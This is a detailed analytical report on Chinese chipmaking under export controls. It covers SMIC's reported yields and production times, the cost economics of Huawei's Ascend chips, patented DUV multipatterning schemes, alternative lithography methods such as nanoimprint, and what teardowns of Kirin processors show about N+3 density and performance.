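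### What yields SMIC actually gets

The published figures come from unnamed sources, and neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed any of them. The best known appeared in the Financial Times in February 2025. Tsai and Li summarize that report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, writing that the 910C's yield on N+2 had reached nearly 40%, that the Ascend line was making money for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield. TechPowerUp's *Huawei Ascend AI Accelerator Production Yields Reportedly "Doubled" in Early 2025* (2025) adds that the yield had been 20% within the previous year.

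Bloomberg later reported yields of roughly 20%, half the 40% reported for Huawei, for the largest dies that SMIC makes on N+2 for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If Cambricon's dies were the size of Huawei's, 40% would correspond to 0.14 defects per square centimetre and 20% to 0.24. Both reports could be accurate, because SMIC may have had more practice with Huawei's design or the two companies may set different standards for speed and voltage.

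It is also unclear whether the Financial Times's 40% figure includes packaging losses. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If the 40% includes those losses, the yield of the dies themselves was about 53%, and the defect density was closer to 0.09. If it doesn't, a wafer with 80 dies yields only 12 finished chips.

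There is hardly any yield data for N+3. An online tipster claimed in 2025 that SMIC's "5 nm" yields were between 60% and 70%, but Jukanlosreve called the rumour invented. Even if true, the claim would mean little without a die size. A 65% yield on a 140 mm² phone die implies about 0.31 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only 29% of the Ascend 950's dies would work. The same 65% on a 400 mm² die would be an excellent result for SMIC.

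N+3 can be expected to have lower yields than N+2, at least at first, because its tighter wiring needs more patterning steps. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* warns that yield can collapse once alignment errors and other variation use up the available margin. A fab near that limit could have a good month followed by a bad one, so a single leaked yield figure is a poor guide to a year's output.

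### Eight months to make a chip

J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated in 2025 that SMIC needed about eight months to make an Ascend 910C. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a repost of an earlier Tom's Hardware article, divides this into six months for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, which adds up to four or five months. The figure of about three months often given for TSMC, as in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), leaves out packaging.

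That still leaves SMIC taking about twice as long to process the wafer. Multipatterning can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's original 7 nm process also used only DUV scanners and was much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better immersion scanners, so wafers wait for them, or that its fabs may have slower tools and less automation. If the wait for scanners is the problem, SMIC would need more of them, which the tool controls are meant to prevent it from getting.

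Slow production ties up money in unfinished wafers. A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month has 120,000 in the fab if each takes six months, and about 65,000 if each takes 100 days. Slow production also slows learning, since engineers who change a step near the start of the process must wait about six months to see its full effect on finished dies. They can test some steps on shorter runs, but according to imec, developing a new process takes a very large number of batches, and EUV saves days or weeks on each because it needs fewer steps.

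### Whether cost is a barrier

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (17 March 2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. Its reasoning, which follows the yield formula, was that the process is new, DUV has limits, and AI dies are much larger than the phone die TechInsights had examined. The firm thought China might continue with N+3 out of national pride, but without commercial success.

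Chinese buyers also get less computing power for their money. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar. If customers could freely buy either chip, Huawei would struggle to sell the 950DT for most work. It might still appeal for jobs that depend on memory bandwidth, where the two chips are about equal per dollar.

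But customers in China can't freely buy either. Tom's Hardware reported this year that Nvidia had not shipped a single H200 to China despite having licences and orders, because Washington required customers to use the chips inside China while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The price of its 950PR had reportedly risen by about 20%. These companies are paying more for a weaker chip, partly because the two governments' rules have kept the H200 out of China.

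Silicon is also a small part of the chip's price. Suppose a finished N+3 wafer costs $15,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. If each wafer yields 41 pairs of working dies and a quarter of the packages fail, the logic in each working chip costs just under $500. Even if the wafer cost 50% more, the logic would account for less than 4% of a $20,000 price. Wafer costs alone would make the chip unprofitable only if yields were extremely low. The Ascend line reportedly lost money until yields reached 40%, which suggests that memory, packaging or development costs were also substantial.

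SMIC's accounts offer limited support for the idea of a captive market. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, nearly tripled its net profit to $479 million and told customers to expect "fairer pricing". *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and profit rose 123% on the year before. But those totals include all of SMIC's older processes, and the company's co-chief executive credited the strong quarter to products such as specialty memory and controller chips, so N+3 could be losing money even though SMIC as a whole is very profitable.

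Money also can't make up for everything lost to low yield. When a fab is full, each bad die takes the place of a chip that China could have used. This matters less if another component limits production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips, and Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei in 2026. If so, a failed logic die costs Huawei a few hundred dollars but barely reduces its output. A failed package is much worse because it can waste scarce HBM. At the 75% survival rate reported for the 910C, a quarter of the memory would be wasted.

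TechInsights' March judgement did not hold up well. Three days after it appeared, Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR and a card built on it, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware both say the chip uses the N+3 process. Epoch AI says it was in mass production in the first quarter, and Huawei's target was about 750,000 for the year. By 5 May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argued that a smaller die with advanced packaging, the approach Huawei had taken with the 950, would give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability.

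The March analysis was right that large dies on N+3 would yield badly, and Huawei seems to have agreed, since it did not make any. But the analysis wrongly assumed that a data-centre chip needs large dies. Nobody has published a yield for the 950's dies, so it is still unknown whether the chip would make money without a protected market.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will be harder to package. Jin (2026), in *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника*, reported in September that Huawei had completed it ahead of schedule and that it was twice as fast as its predecessor. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3 as well, so most of the extra speed will have to come from putting more silicon in each package. Each added die is another part that can fail during assembly, and a failure will destroy more working silicon than it does in the 950.

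## Other patterning methods in patents and prototypes

SMIC's tightest wires are 32.5 nm apart, but Chinese companies have applied for patents on ways to reach 28, 24 and 21 nm with the scanners they already own. Other developers, in China and abroad, want to rely less on scanners, or not use them at all, by stamping the pattern onto the wafer, growing it from polymers, or drawing it with electrons or atoms. Any of these methods could weaken the EUV block if it worked in volume. The methods in the patent applications are closest to production because they need no new kind of machine.

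### Three Chinese filings

SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker that works closely with Huawei, applied for its patent in September 2021, a year before the October 2022 controls, and received it in late 2023, according to Asia Times (2024). In ordinary SAQP, the fab cuts the lines at the end, when they are already at their final pitch. SiCarrier moves the cutting into the middle of the process. Chen, in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, gives the order of steps:

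1. The fab prints mandrels and makes a first set of spacers from them, as in ordinary SAQP.
2. Another exposure cuts these spacers wherever a line should end.
3. A fresh film coats the cut spacers, leaving narrow trenches between them, and the fab fills the trenches with a different material.
4. One more exposure marks where the strips of filler should break, and etching transfers the pattern to the layer below.

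The finished lines come from the spacers and the strips of filler, and the film from step 3 separates them. A 28 nm pitch needs mandrels 112 nm apart (4 × 28 nm), which any immersion scanner can print.

The main gain is a larger margin for error in the cuts. In step 2, only half the lines exist, spaced 56 nm apart. If each is 14 nm wide, a cut of the ideal width can drift 21 nm before it damages a neighbour or leaves part of the line it is meant to cut intact. With all the lines present, the margin would be 7 nm. Chen calculates that three masks are enough for wires 28 nm apart, roughly what a 5 nm node needs, provided that designers place the cuts on a diagonal grid. Placing line breaks closer together requires more masks.

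SMIC's own patent application, first filed in China in October 2024, addresses the rigid line widths of SAQP. According to Chen in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, SMIC would use SAQP at a 24 nm pitch in some zones of the chip and litho-etch-litho-etch at pitches down to 38 nm in others. Separate zones would normally require extra masks, but SMIC would use some masks for both. One would print half of the looser pattern and also open small areas in the dense zone, where ion implantation would make the spacers resistant to etching and so prevent wires from forming.

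The whole layer takes five masks, and Chen counts up to five for the dense zone alone, so the looser zone adds process steps but no exposures. Five exposures would cut an immersion scanner's rate from 275 wafers an hour to 55. A standard cell in the dense zone would be 156 nm tall, within the range of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes, but every circuit in the looser zone takes up more room. Chen concludes that SMIC is choosing flexibility over density.

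Huawei's filing has the tightest target pitch. Li dates it to June 2022 in *Huawei patent reveals DUV method to replicate 2nm-class chipmaking without EUV*, and Gizmochina (2025) reports that it describes a 21 nm metal pitch made with an optimised form of SAQP and four DUV exposures. The mandrels would be 84 nm apart, which is above the 76 nm minimum for a single exposure. Huawei would need fewer exposures but have almost no room for uneven lines, because imec's limit on variation at pitches in this range is 0.5 nm.

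The node names attached to these filings come mostly from journalists. Gizmochina calls a 21 nm pitch "2 nm-class", while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* assigns pitches of 21 to 24 nm to the 3 nm generation. Readers pointed out that the Huawei application linked in that article was several years old and did not mention 3 nm.

A patent applicant must show that an idea is new, but need not show good yield or have made a working wafer. The novelty requirement even favours odd processes. Chen sketches a simpler version of SMIC's method that also needs five masks, and remarks that it would be too mundane for a patent application. A fab might well prefer the simpler version. The filings show that Chinese firms were planning for pitches well below 32.5 nm as early as 2021. But in 2026, almost five years after SiCarrier applied for its patent, SMIC is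 still shipping a looser pitch than any of the three filings describe. A 28 nm pitch could be too hard, or SMIC may not yet be able to make it cheaply enough, or it may see more to gain from improving yields first.

### Nanoimprint lithography

Nanoimprint lithography stamps the pattern into the resist. *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025) describes Canon's machine, the most advanced of its kind. An inkjet printer places droplets of liquid resist on one field of the wafer. The machine then lowers a transparent quartz template with the pattern cut into it at full size. The template's centre is bowed out by about 10 micrometres to push excess resist outward. The machine aligns the template using marks on the wafer that are visible through the quartz, hardens the resist with a flash of ultraviolet light, lifts the template off and moves to the next field.

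No lens limits the resolution, so it depends on how finely the template maker can write the pattern. Canon (2024) gives a minimum line width of 14 nm, which it equates with the 5 nm node. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, has printed lines with a 14 nm half-pitch (28 nm pitch) in a single imprint. SiCarrier's method needs three exposures for that pitch. However, Koch and Patel report that Kioxia and the American memory maker Micron are both testing Canon's tool and think features below 20 nm may need double patterning because the template's edges are too rough.

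The speed comparison is closer than the headline figures suggest. Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds, other tasks add a tenth, and a wafer has about 100 fields:

1.3 × 1.1 × 100 = 143 seconds per wafer, or 25 wafers an hour

Canon sells the machine as a set of four such cells, which together process 100 wafers an hour. ASML advertises 220 for its leading EUV scanners, so replacing one of them on a single-exposure layer would take more than two of Canon's sets. But a Chinese fab would be replacing an immersion scanner, which finishes only 92 wafers an hour on a 28 nm layer that needs three exposures. One Canon set is about as fast on that layer. Koch and Patel estimate that a four-cell machine's price is about a tenth of an EUV scanner's, and that its tool cost per wafer is about a quarter of EUV's, not counting templates.

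Template wear may make nanoimprint lithography uneconomical. Customers told Koch and Patel that a template lasts about 50 wafers, because fragments of the pattern break off under repeated stamping. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a slide presentation from Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary, gives a lifetime of 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. For each imprinted layer, a fab starting 20,000 wafers a month would need 400 templates a month at the customers' figure, or ten at Canon's. A photomask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers.

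Canon's replication machine is designed to copy four templates an hour, so making 400 is feasible, but inspecting them is much harder. A template that lasts 50 wafers wears out in two hours, and Koch and Patel estimate that inspecting it takes about as long. Resnick concedes in slides that electron-beam inspection is too slow and that optical inspection can't resolve small enough defects.

The defect figures also look better for memory than for logic. Over five months, Canon measured at most 0.03 random defects per square centimetre on a test pattern, which Resnick describes as good enough for mass production of 3D flash memory. Flash chips have spare blocks that can replace bad ones. On a 400 mm² logic die like those in the Ascend 950, one layer at that rate would ruin about 11% of the dies if every defect were fatal. Five such layers would add 0.15 defects per square centimetre, slightly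 more than the 0.14 assumed earlier for SMIC's whole process. Template wear would add more. Resnick pairs the 80-lot lifetime with a rise of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which seems to be the point at which Canon retires a template. If so, the defects from wear alone could ruin up to a third of the Ascend dies.

Overlay error is another obstacle. Canon specifies 4 nm or less. Resnick reports averages of 2.2 to 2.4 nm against a layer printed by an immersion scanner. That would use up nearly all of the 2.4 nm that ASML allows for a 5 nm process and most of the 3.5 nm it allows for a 7 nm process. Koch and Patel consider Canon's overlay error about four times too large. One reason for the error is that Canon's machine reads alignment marks only at the corners of each field, while ASML's scanners read about ten times as many across the wafer.

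Canon shipped a nanoimprint machine in September 2024 to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, for development and prototypes. Accounts conflict on whether nanoimprint has been used commercially. *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, repeats a consultancy's claim that Samsung used nanoimprint to mass-produce flash memory in 2020, but also describes the work at Samsung and a few other firms as internal validation. Kioxia and Micron were still only testing the tool in 2025, and their engineers named defects as its biggest weakness.

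#### Chinese nanoimprint tools

In August 2025, Prinano, a Hangzhou start-up, announced its first delivery of a semiconductor nanoimprint machine. *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (van Gerven, 2025) says the machine's resolution was reportedly comparable to Canon's, but its overlay and throughput remained open questions. In June 2026 the company said it had validated mass production of photonic chips, which process light for communications, sensing and lidar, on 200 mm wafers with a different machine, the PL-AS. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports Prinano's claim that this costs about a tenth as much as DUV.

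The PL-AS presses a template against the whole wafer at once and can form lines under 10 nm wide, but TrendForce says only that its alignment is better than 100 nm, which is far too loose for an advanced logic chip. Photonic chips can tolerate this because they usually have fewer than ten aligned layers, according to Huxiu, while advanced logic chips have dozens. TrendForce adds that Prinano does not intend to compete in processors or AI chips. Other Chinese makers also work on less demanding products. Qingdao Tianren Micro-Nano, for example, builds about 30 machines a year, mainly for augmented-reality lenses and biochips.

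American controls cover any nanoimprint machine that can make features of 45 nm or less, as well as templates for controlled chips (Federal Register, 2024). But Canon's machine comes from Japan, and Koch and Patel argue that Japanese rules do not prohibit a buyer from re-exporting it to a leading Chinese fab. They think SMIC or Huawei might try one despite its defects, for lack of alternatives.

### Directed self-assembly

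Directed self-assembly forms fine lines from a block copolymer, a material whose molecules each consist of two different plastics joined end to end. The fab coats the wafer with a film of the copolymer and heats it. The two plastics repel each other, so they separate into alternating stripes whose width depends on the length of the molecules. A coarser pattern from a scanner guides the stripes into place. An etch then removes one of the plastics and leaves the other as a mask.

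Intel's engineers reported in *Directed self-assembly enhanced EUV multi-patterning for low variability metal pitch scaling* (2024) that they combined directed self-assembly with EUV and spacers to make metal lines at a pitch of 18 nm and below. The polymer smoothed out errors in the EUV pattern, so Intel could cut the exposure dose by 60%, which should let the scanner work faster. The process still needs an EUV scanner.

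A Chinese fab could in principle guide the polymer with a DUV pattern. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, Chen suggests self-assembly as one way to simplify the repeated spacer steps of SAQP. The lines would still need cutting, and any misarranged stripes would become defects. The American list does not name directed self-assembly, and its entry on coating and baking machines covers only those for EUV resist. American suppliers still need a licence to equip advanced Chinese fabs, whatever the machine.

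### Electron beams

An electron beam can draw a pattern straight onto a wafer without a mask. An archived equipment page from NIST, the US standards agency, lists a laboratory machine that writes lines under 10 nm wide with an overlay error of 15 nm or less. Electron beams are slower than scanners because they write a pattern spot by spot, while a scanner exposes a whole field in a fraction of a second. Multi-beam machines write faster by using hundreds of thousands of beams that switch on and off independently, and mask makers use them to write photomasks and nanoimprint templates.

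Koch and Patel say that writing a modern mask takes at least eight hours. The pattern on a photomask is four times larger than on the wafer in each direction and covers about 137 cm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², about five times as much, so writing one layer on one wafer at the same speed would take about 41 hours. An EUV scanner at its advertised 220 wafers an hour would be around 9,000 times faster. Around 2010, developers proposed a wafer-writing machine with many beam columns that might reach five wafers an hour, still far too slow for a large fab.

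The controls on electron-beam machines matter mostly because these machines make masks. The American list covers machines that write directly on wafers if their beam is 15 nm wide or less, or if their overlay error is under 27 nm, so it would cover the NIST machine. It also covers advanced mask writers. Nanoimprint depends on mask writers more than ordinary lithography does, because its templates lack the fourfold magnification of photomasks. Koch and Patel put the smallest features on today's most advanced photomasks at about 40 nm, while a nanoimprint template for critical layers would need features of about 20 nm. A Chinese company that replaced its scanners with nanoimprint would therefore still need a restricted machine to make the templates.

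### X-rays and atoms

Classic X-ray lithography prints a mask's shadow by shining X-rays through a full-size mask held just above the wafer. The shadow blurs by roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap. With 1 nm X-rays and a gap of 10 micrometres, the blur is about 100 nm. Printing 14 nm lines would require a gap of about 0.2 micrometres, held across the whole field without the mask touching the wafer. Chipmakers eventually dropped the method. The American list still covers X-ray scanners because it includes machines with any light source whose wavelength is below 193 nm.

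A newer American project uses a particle accelerator to make EUV light. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) reports a $150 million award for a prototype free-electron laser meant to supply more powerful EUV light. The laser would replace only the light source, so its users would still need the rest of an EUV scanner.

Lace Lithography, a start-up in Bergen, Norway, uses helium atoms to make patterns. According to RadioLocman's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL*, the atoms are metastable, meaning they carry stored energy that they release when they hit the surface. They pass through a mask whose openings attract them slightly, which helps shape the pattern. The project's stated minimum feature size is 2 nm. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Lace had built prototypes and hoped to have a test tool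 in a pilot fab around 2029. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the technology as a proof of concept due to reach the market in 2031. The American list does not name atom beams.

Lace has not published throughput or defect figures, and nobody could work them out from a picture of a 2 nm feature. A microscope image one micrometre square covers a hundred-millionth of a square centimetre. At Canon's rate of 0.03 defects per square centimetre, an engineer would have to examine more than three billion such images, on average, to find one defect. An image can prove that a method reached a certain resolution once, but engineers would have to pattern whole wafers repeatedly to learn whether it would yield working chips.

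### Where the methods could help

| Method | Finest pattern | Wafers per hour | Defects and overlay | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV multipatterning in the Chinese filings | 21–28 nm pitch, on paper | 55–92 per layer | No figures published | SMIC ships a 32.5 nm pitch |
| Nanoimprint, Canon | 28 nm pitch | 100 per four-cell machine | Up to 0.03 random defects per cm²; overlay 2.2–2.4 nm | Memory makers are testing it |
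| Nanoimprint, Prinano PL-AS | Lines under 10 nm | No figure published | Alignment better than 100 nm | Photonic chips |
| Directed self-assembly | 18 nm pitch, with EUV | Depends on the scanner | Low defects, according to Intel | Development |
| Electron-beam writing | Lines under 10 nm | About 0.02 at mask-writing speed | Overlay 15 nm or less | Masks, templates and research |
| Helium atoms | 2 nm features, by the project's figure | No figure published | No figure published | Prototypes; pilot tool planned for 2029 |

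Nanoimprint has the best chance of taking over some layers. Tom's Hardware notes that certain layers of a logic chip tolerate looser overlay and more defects than the most critical ones. But the least critical layers tend to be coarse enough for an immersion scanner to print in one or two exposures, so nanoimprint might save SMIC money there without making its chips denser. Memory is a better fit, because its patterns are regular and its spare cells can replace faulty ones. That could matter for HBM, which is in short supply in China, but HBM is made of DRAM, which needs tighter overlay than flash. A Chinese memory maker would also first have to obtain Canon's machine or wait for Prinano to improve its alignment greatly.

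Directed self-assembly could replace some of the scanner work in forming dense lines, but a fab would still need a scanner to print the guide pattern and the cuts. Electron-beam writing could produce prototype chips in tiny numbers. The methods in the DUV filings remain the most realistic route for the layers that limit SMIC's density, and they would require SMIC to use its immersion scanners more heavily.

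## What teardowns of recent Chinese chips show

Several laboratories have cut open processors from Huawei phones. Their measurements are the best public evidence of what SMIC can make, because they come from chips on sale rather than from patents or leaks. The newest process they have examined, N+3, is slightly denser than TSMC's N6. But the phone processor SMIC makes with it is only about as fast as rivals from three years earlier, and it uses far more energy than current ones. Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chips also use N+3, so the phone measurements matter for AI compute too.

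### How a teardown works

Engineers take the processor out of the phone, remove its package and photograph the bare die. This photograph, called a die shot, shows the processor cores, graphics units and memory as separate blocks, which they can measure and compare with those on earlier chips. Markings on the die and package can show the chip's designer and packaging date.

Transistors are too small to see this way, so the lab cuts a very thin slice and sends electrons through it in a transmission electron microscope. For their June 2026 teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner sliced the chip in two directions. A cut across the fins shows their shape, the height of the standard cells and the even-numbered wiring layers. A cut across the gates shows the odd-numbered wiring layers and the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next.

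Electron microscopes can also identify materials, because each element gives off its own pattern of X-rays under the beam. One of Ahmad and Wagner's slices had rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which made no sense for logic. The X-rays showed that the cut had missed the graphics logic and landed in the memory beside it. Some labs also test individual transistors. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* reports electrical measurements from one region of an earlier Huawei processor.

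Engineers infer how a layer was patterned from its pitch and line widths, because no image shows how many times a scanner exposed it. With a DUV scanner, a pitch below about 38 nm points to SAQP. Line widths provide a check, because SADP leaves two alternating widths and SAQP up to four. Ahmad and Wagner found four groups of widths in N+3's lowest metal layer (M0), at a pitch of 32.5 nm. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, have two groups.

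The fins were harder to interpret. In the processor cores, neighbouring fins are about 32 nm apart, but the distance between pairs of fins alternates between 78 and 88 nm. Mandrels printed at two different spacings could explain this, but that would be unusual and complicated. After comparing the cores with the memory, where the fins repeat in a different pattern, Ahmad and Wagner inferred a single set of mandrels 128 nm apart, which SAQP divides into a 32 nm grid. Since 78 and 88 aren't multiples of 32, the grid can't be perfectly even, and this reconstruction is less certain than the measurements.

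### From a bitcoin miner to a flagship phone

In 2022, TechInsights found SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip in a bitcoin mining machine, as it announced in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. Mining chips make an easy first product. TechInsights considered them less sensitive than other chips to process variation, according to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*.

Analysts disagreed about whether this process, N+1, was really 7 nm. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, the chip analyst Jones (2022) noted that its gate pitch and second-level metal pitch matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins were further apart. But SMIC had made the cells only six wiring tracks tall, against 8.25 at TSMC's 10 nm, and had used single diffusion breaks. These choices gave a density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), close to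 the first 7 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung, so Jones accepted the label. TechInsights also concluded that the process was 7 nm, based on the size of the cells. Jones rejected the claim that SMIC had simply copied TSMC, because SMIC's pitches were looser and some of its layout techniques were more advanced.

In the summer of 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone with the Kirin 9000s processor. TechInsights measured its die at 107 mm², 2% larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process before the controls ended that business. TechInsights identified the new chip's process as SMIC's N+2. Its gate, fin and lower metal pitches were tighter than in SMIC's 14 nm process but looser than in 5 nm processes. A phone processor is harder to make than a mining chip because it combines many kinds of circuit on one die.

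Huawei then stayed on N+2 for about two years. The Kirin 9020, in the Mate 70 series, had the same minimum feature sizes as the 9000s, according to a TechInsights analysis that Wccftech quotes, and a die 15% larger than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9010. During this period, teardowns disproved two rumours of a SMIC 5 nm chip. Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei* reports that the Kirin 9006C, in a Huawei laptop, was a TSMC chip packaged in the 35th week of 2020. In June 2025, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* traced another laptop chip to N+2.

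SMIC's N+3 process first appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030 from the chip's structure and dimensions. The newest teardown, from October 2026, is of the Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an N+3 die that does most of the computing, bonded to an N+2 die that holds the caches. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. If the identification is right, Huawei's best phone chip still used N+3 almost a year after the process first went on sale.

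### The dimensions of N+3

For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner cut open the Helio G99, a small processor for budget phones that TSMC makes for the Taiwanese company MediaTek on N6. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, 57 nm, and their cells are 228 nm and 240 nm tall, respectively. Their wiring differs more. The N+2 column in the table is partly calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

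| Pitch | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Fin | – | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| M0, the lowest metal layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm |

SMIC fits three M1 wires over every two gates, while TSMC's N6 has one per gate, so SMIC's wires are much closer together. This gives designers more room to route signals inside a cell but makes the layer harder to pattern. SMIC also puts contacts over the active gates, which TSMC does not do in N6. Both use single diffusion breaks.

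SMIC's fins are also taller for their width than N6's, at about 9.5 to 1 against 7.8 to 1, so each can carry more current. Ahmad and Wagner warn that these figures come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. The most tightly spaced wires look less well made. Their trenches narrow visibly towards the bottom, more than those in the layers above, and contain more of the barrier material that lines the copper. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without gaps.

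Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030 Pro, even in its fastest core, where a TSMC customer could have used three-fin cells. They suggest this is because SMIC has fewer customers to justify a second set of cells, and because Chinese design software is more limited.

According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little improvement from N+2 to N+3 in fin pitch, gate pitch or basic transistor geometry, whereas Ahmad and Wagner found the gate pitch 9.5% tighter. The firms may only disagree about whether 9.5% is much of an improvement, but the gate pitch affects the comparison with TSMC, because N+3 would be less dense than N6 if it had N+2's gate pitch.

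The die shots support Ahmad and Wagner's cell dimensions. Huawei left the design of the Kirin's middle-sized processor cores almost unchanged between the 9020 and the 9030, but each core shrank by about 22%. Their dimensions imply a shrink of 18%, and better layout plausibly accounts for the rest. If only the cell height had changed, the expected shrink would be 9.5%, and layout would have to explain more than half of the improvement.

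### Working out the density

Ahmad and Wagner calculate density with the Bohr metric, named after Intel's Mark Bohr, which combines two common cells. A two-input NAND gate counts for 60% and a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit, for 40%. With single diffusion breaks, the NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide. A flip-flop with 32 transistors across 19 gate pitches reproduces all their published densities, so the metric works out as:

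density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height)

For N+3, that gives 1.474 / (57 nm × 228 nm) = 0.0001134 transistors per square nanometre, or 113.4 MTr/mm². Density therefore varies inversely with gate pitch times cell height, and anyone can check the other figures by scaling from this one:

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Product | Density (MTr/mm²) |
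|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | 15,876 nm² | 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 13,680 nm² | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 12,996 nm² | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4, projected | 54 nm | 198 nm | 10,692 nm² | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5, projected | 53 nm | 170 nm | 9,010 nm² | 163.6 |

N+3's entire lead over N6 comes from cells that are 5% shorter. The formula doesn't include the 32.5 nm wires, but they let SMIC fit five M0 wires between the power lines of a short cell.

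The metric covers only logic cells at their densest. Large chips also contain a lot of on-chip memory. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's memory shrank by about 19% from N+2, but N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7 nm-class process, so part of the gain was catching up with other processes in that class. The Kirin 9030 Pro's system cache, shared by the whole chip, stores only 66% as much per square millimetre as its memory cells would allow in theory, because the supporting circuits also take up space.

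Huawei publishes much higher densities. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, puts the Kirin 9030 Pro at about 155 MTr/mm² and the Kirin 9050 Pro at about 238, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The first number is 37% above the Bohr figure for the same chip, so Huawei must be counting differently. For the second, Huawei adds the transistors on two stacked dies and divides by the area of one. Neither number can be compared with the densities in the table.

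### Speed and power

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design. The core runs at 2.75 GHz, while current Apple and Qualcomm chips run at more than 4 GHz, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

The Huawei chip is much further behind in power use. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's small low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core on integer work and draws 1 watt, against 4.5 watts. It therefore does 1.2 × 4.5 = 5.4 times as much work with the same energy. The comparison favors Apple somewhat, because Apple's core was built for efficiency and Huawei's for speed. But Apple's fast M1 core, from 2020, draws about the same power as Huawei's and is 57% faster.

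SMIC's process accounts for only part of this gap. The M1 core does 35% more work per clock cycle, which depends largely on its design, and its clock is about 16% faster. The effects of design and process are hard to separate, because a denser process gives designers more transistors for wider cores and larger caches, and a better process lets chips run at lower voltage. Separating them cleanly would require making the same core on both processes.

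Graphics improved most, with the Kirin 9030 Pro running 70% to 79% faster than the 9020 in two standard tests, roughly what its extra graphics units and higher clock speed would predict. The fastest current phones were still 2.4 to 3.2 times faster. In the CPU, the smallest cores became 45% more energy-efficient on integer work, but the middle cores became 7% less efficient. Both kinds of core also failed to hold their rated top speeds, which suggests a limit from heat, power or stability.

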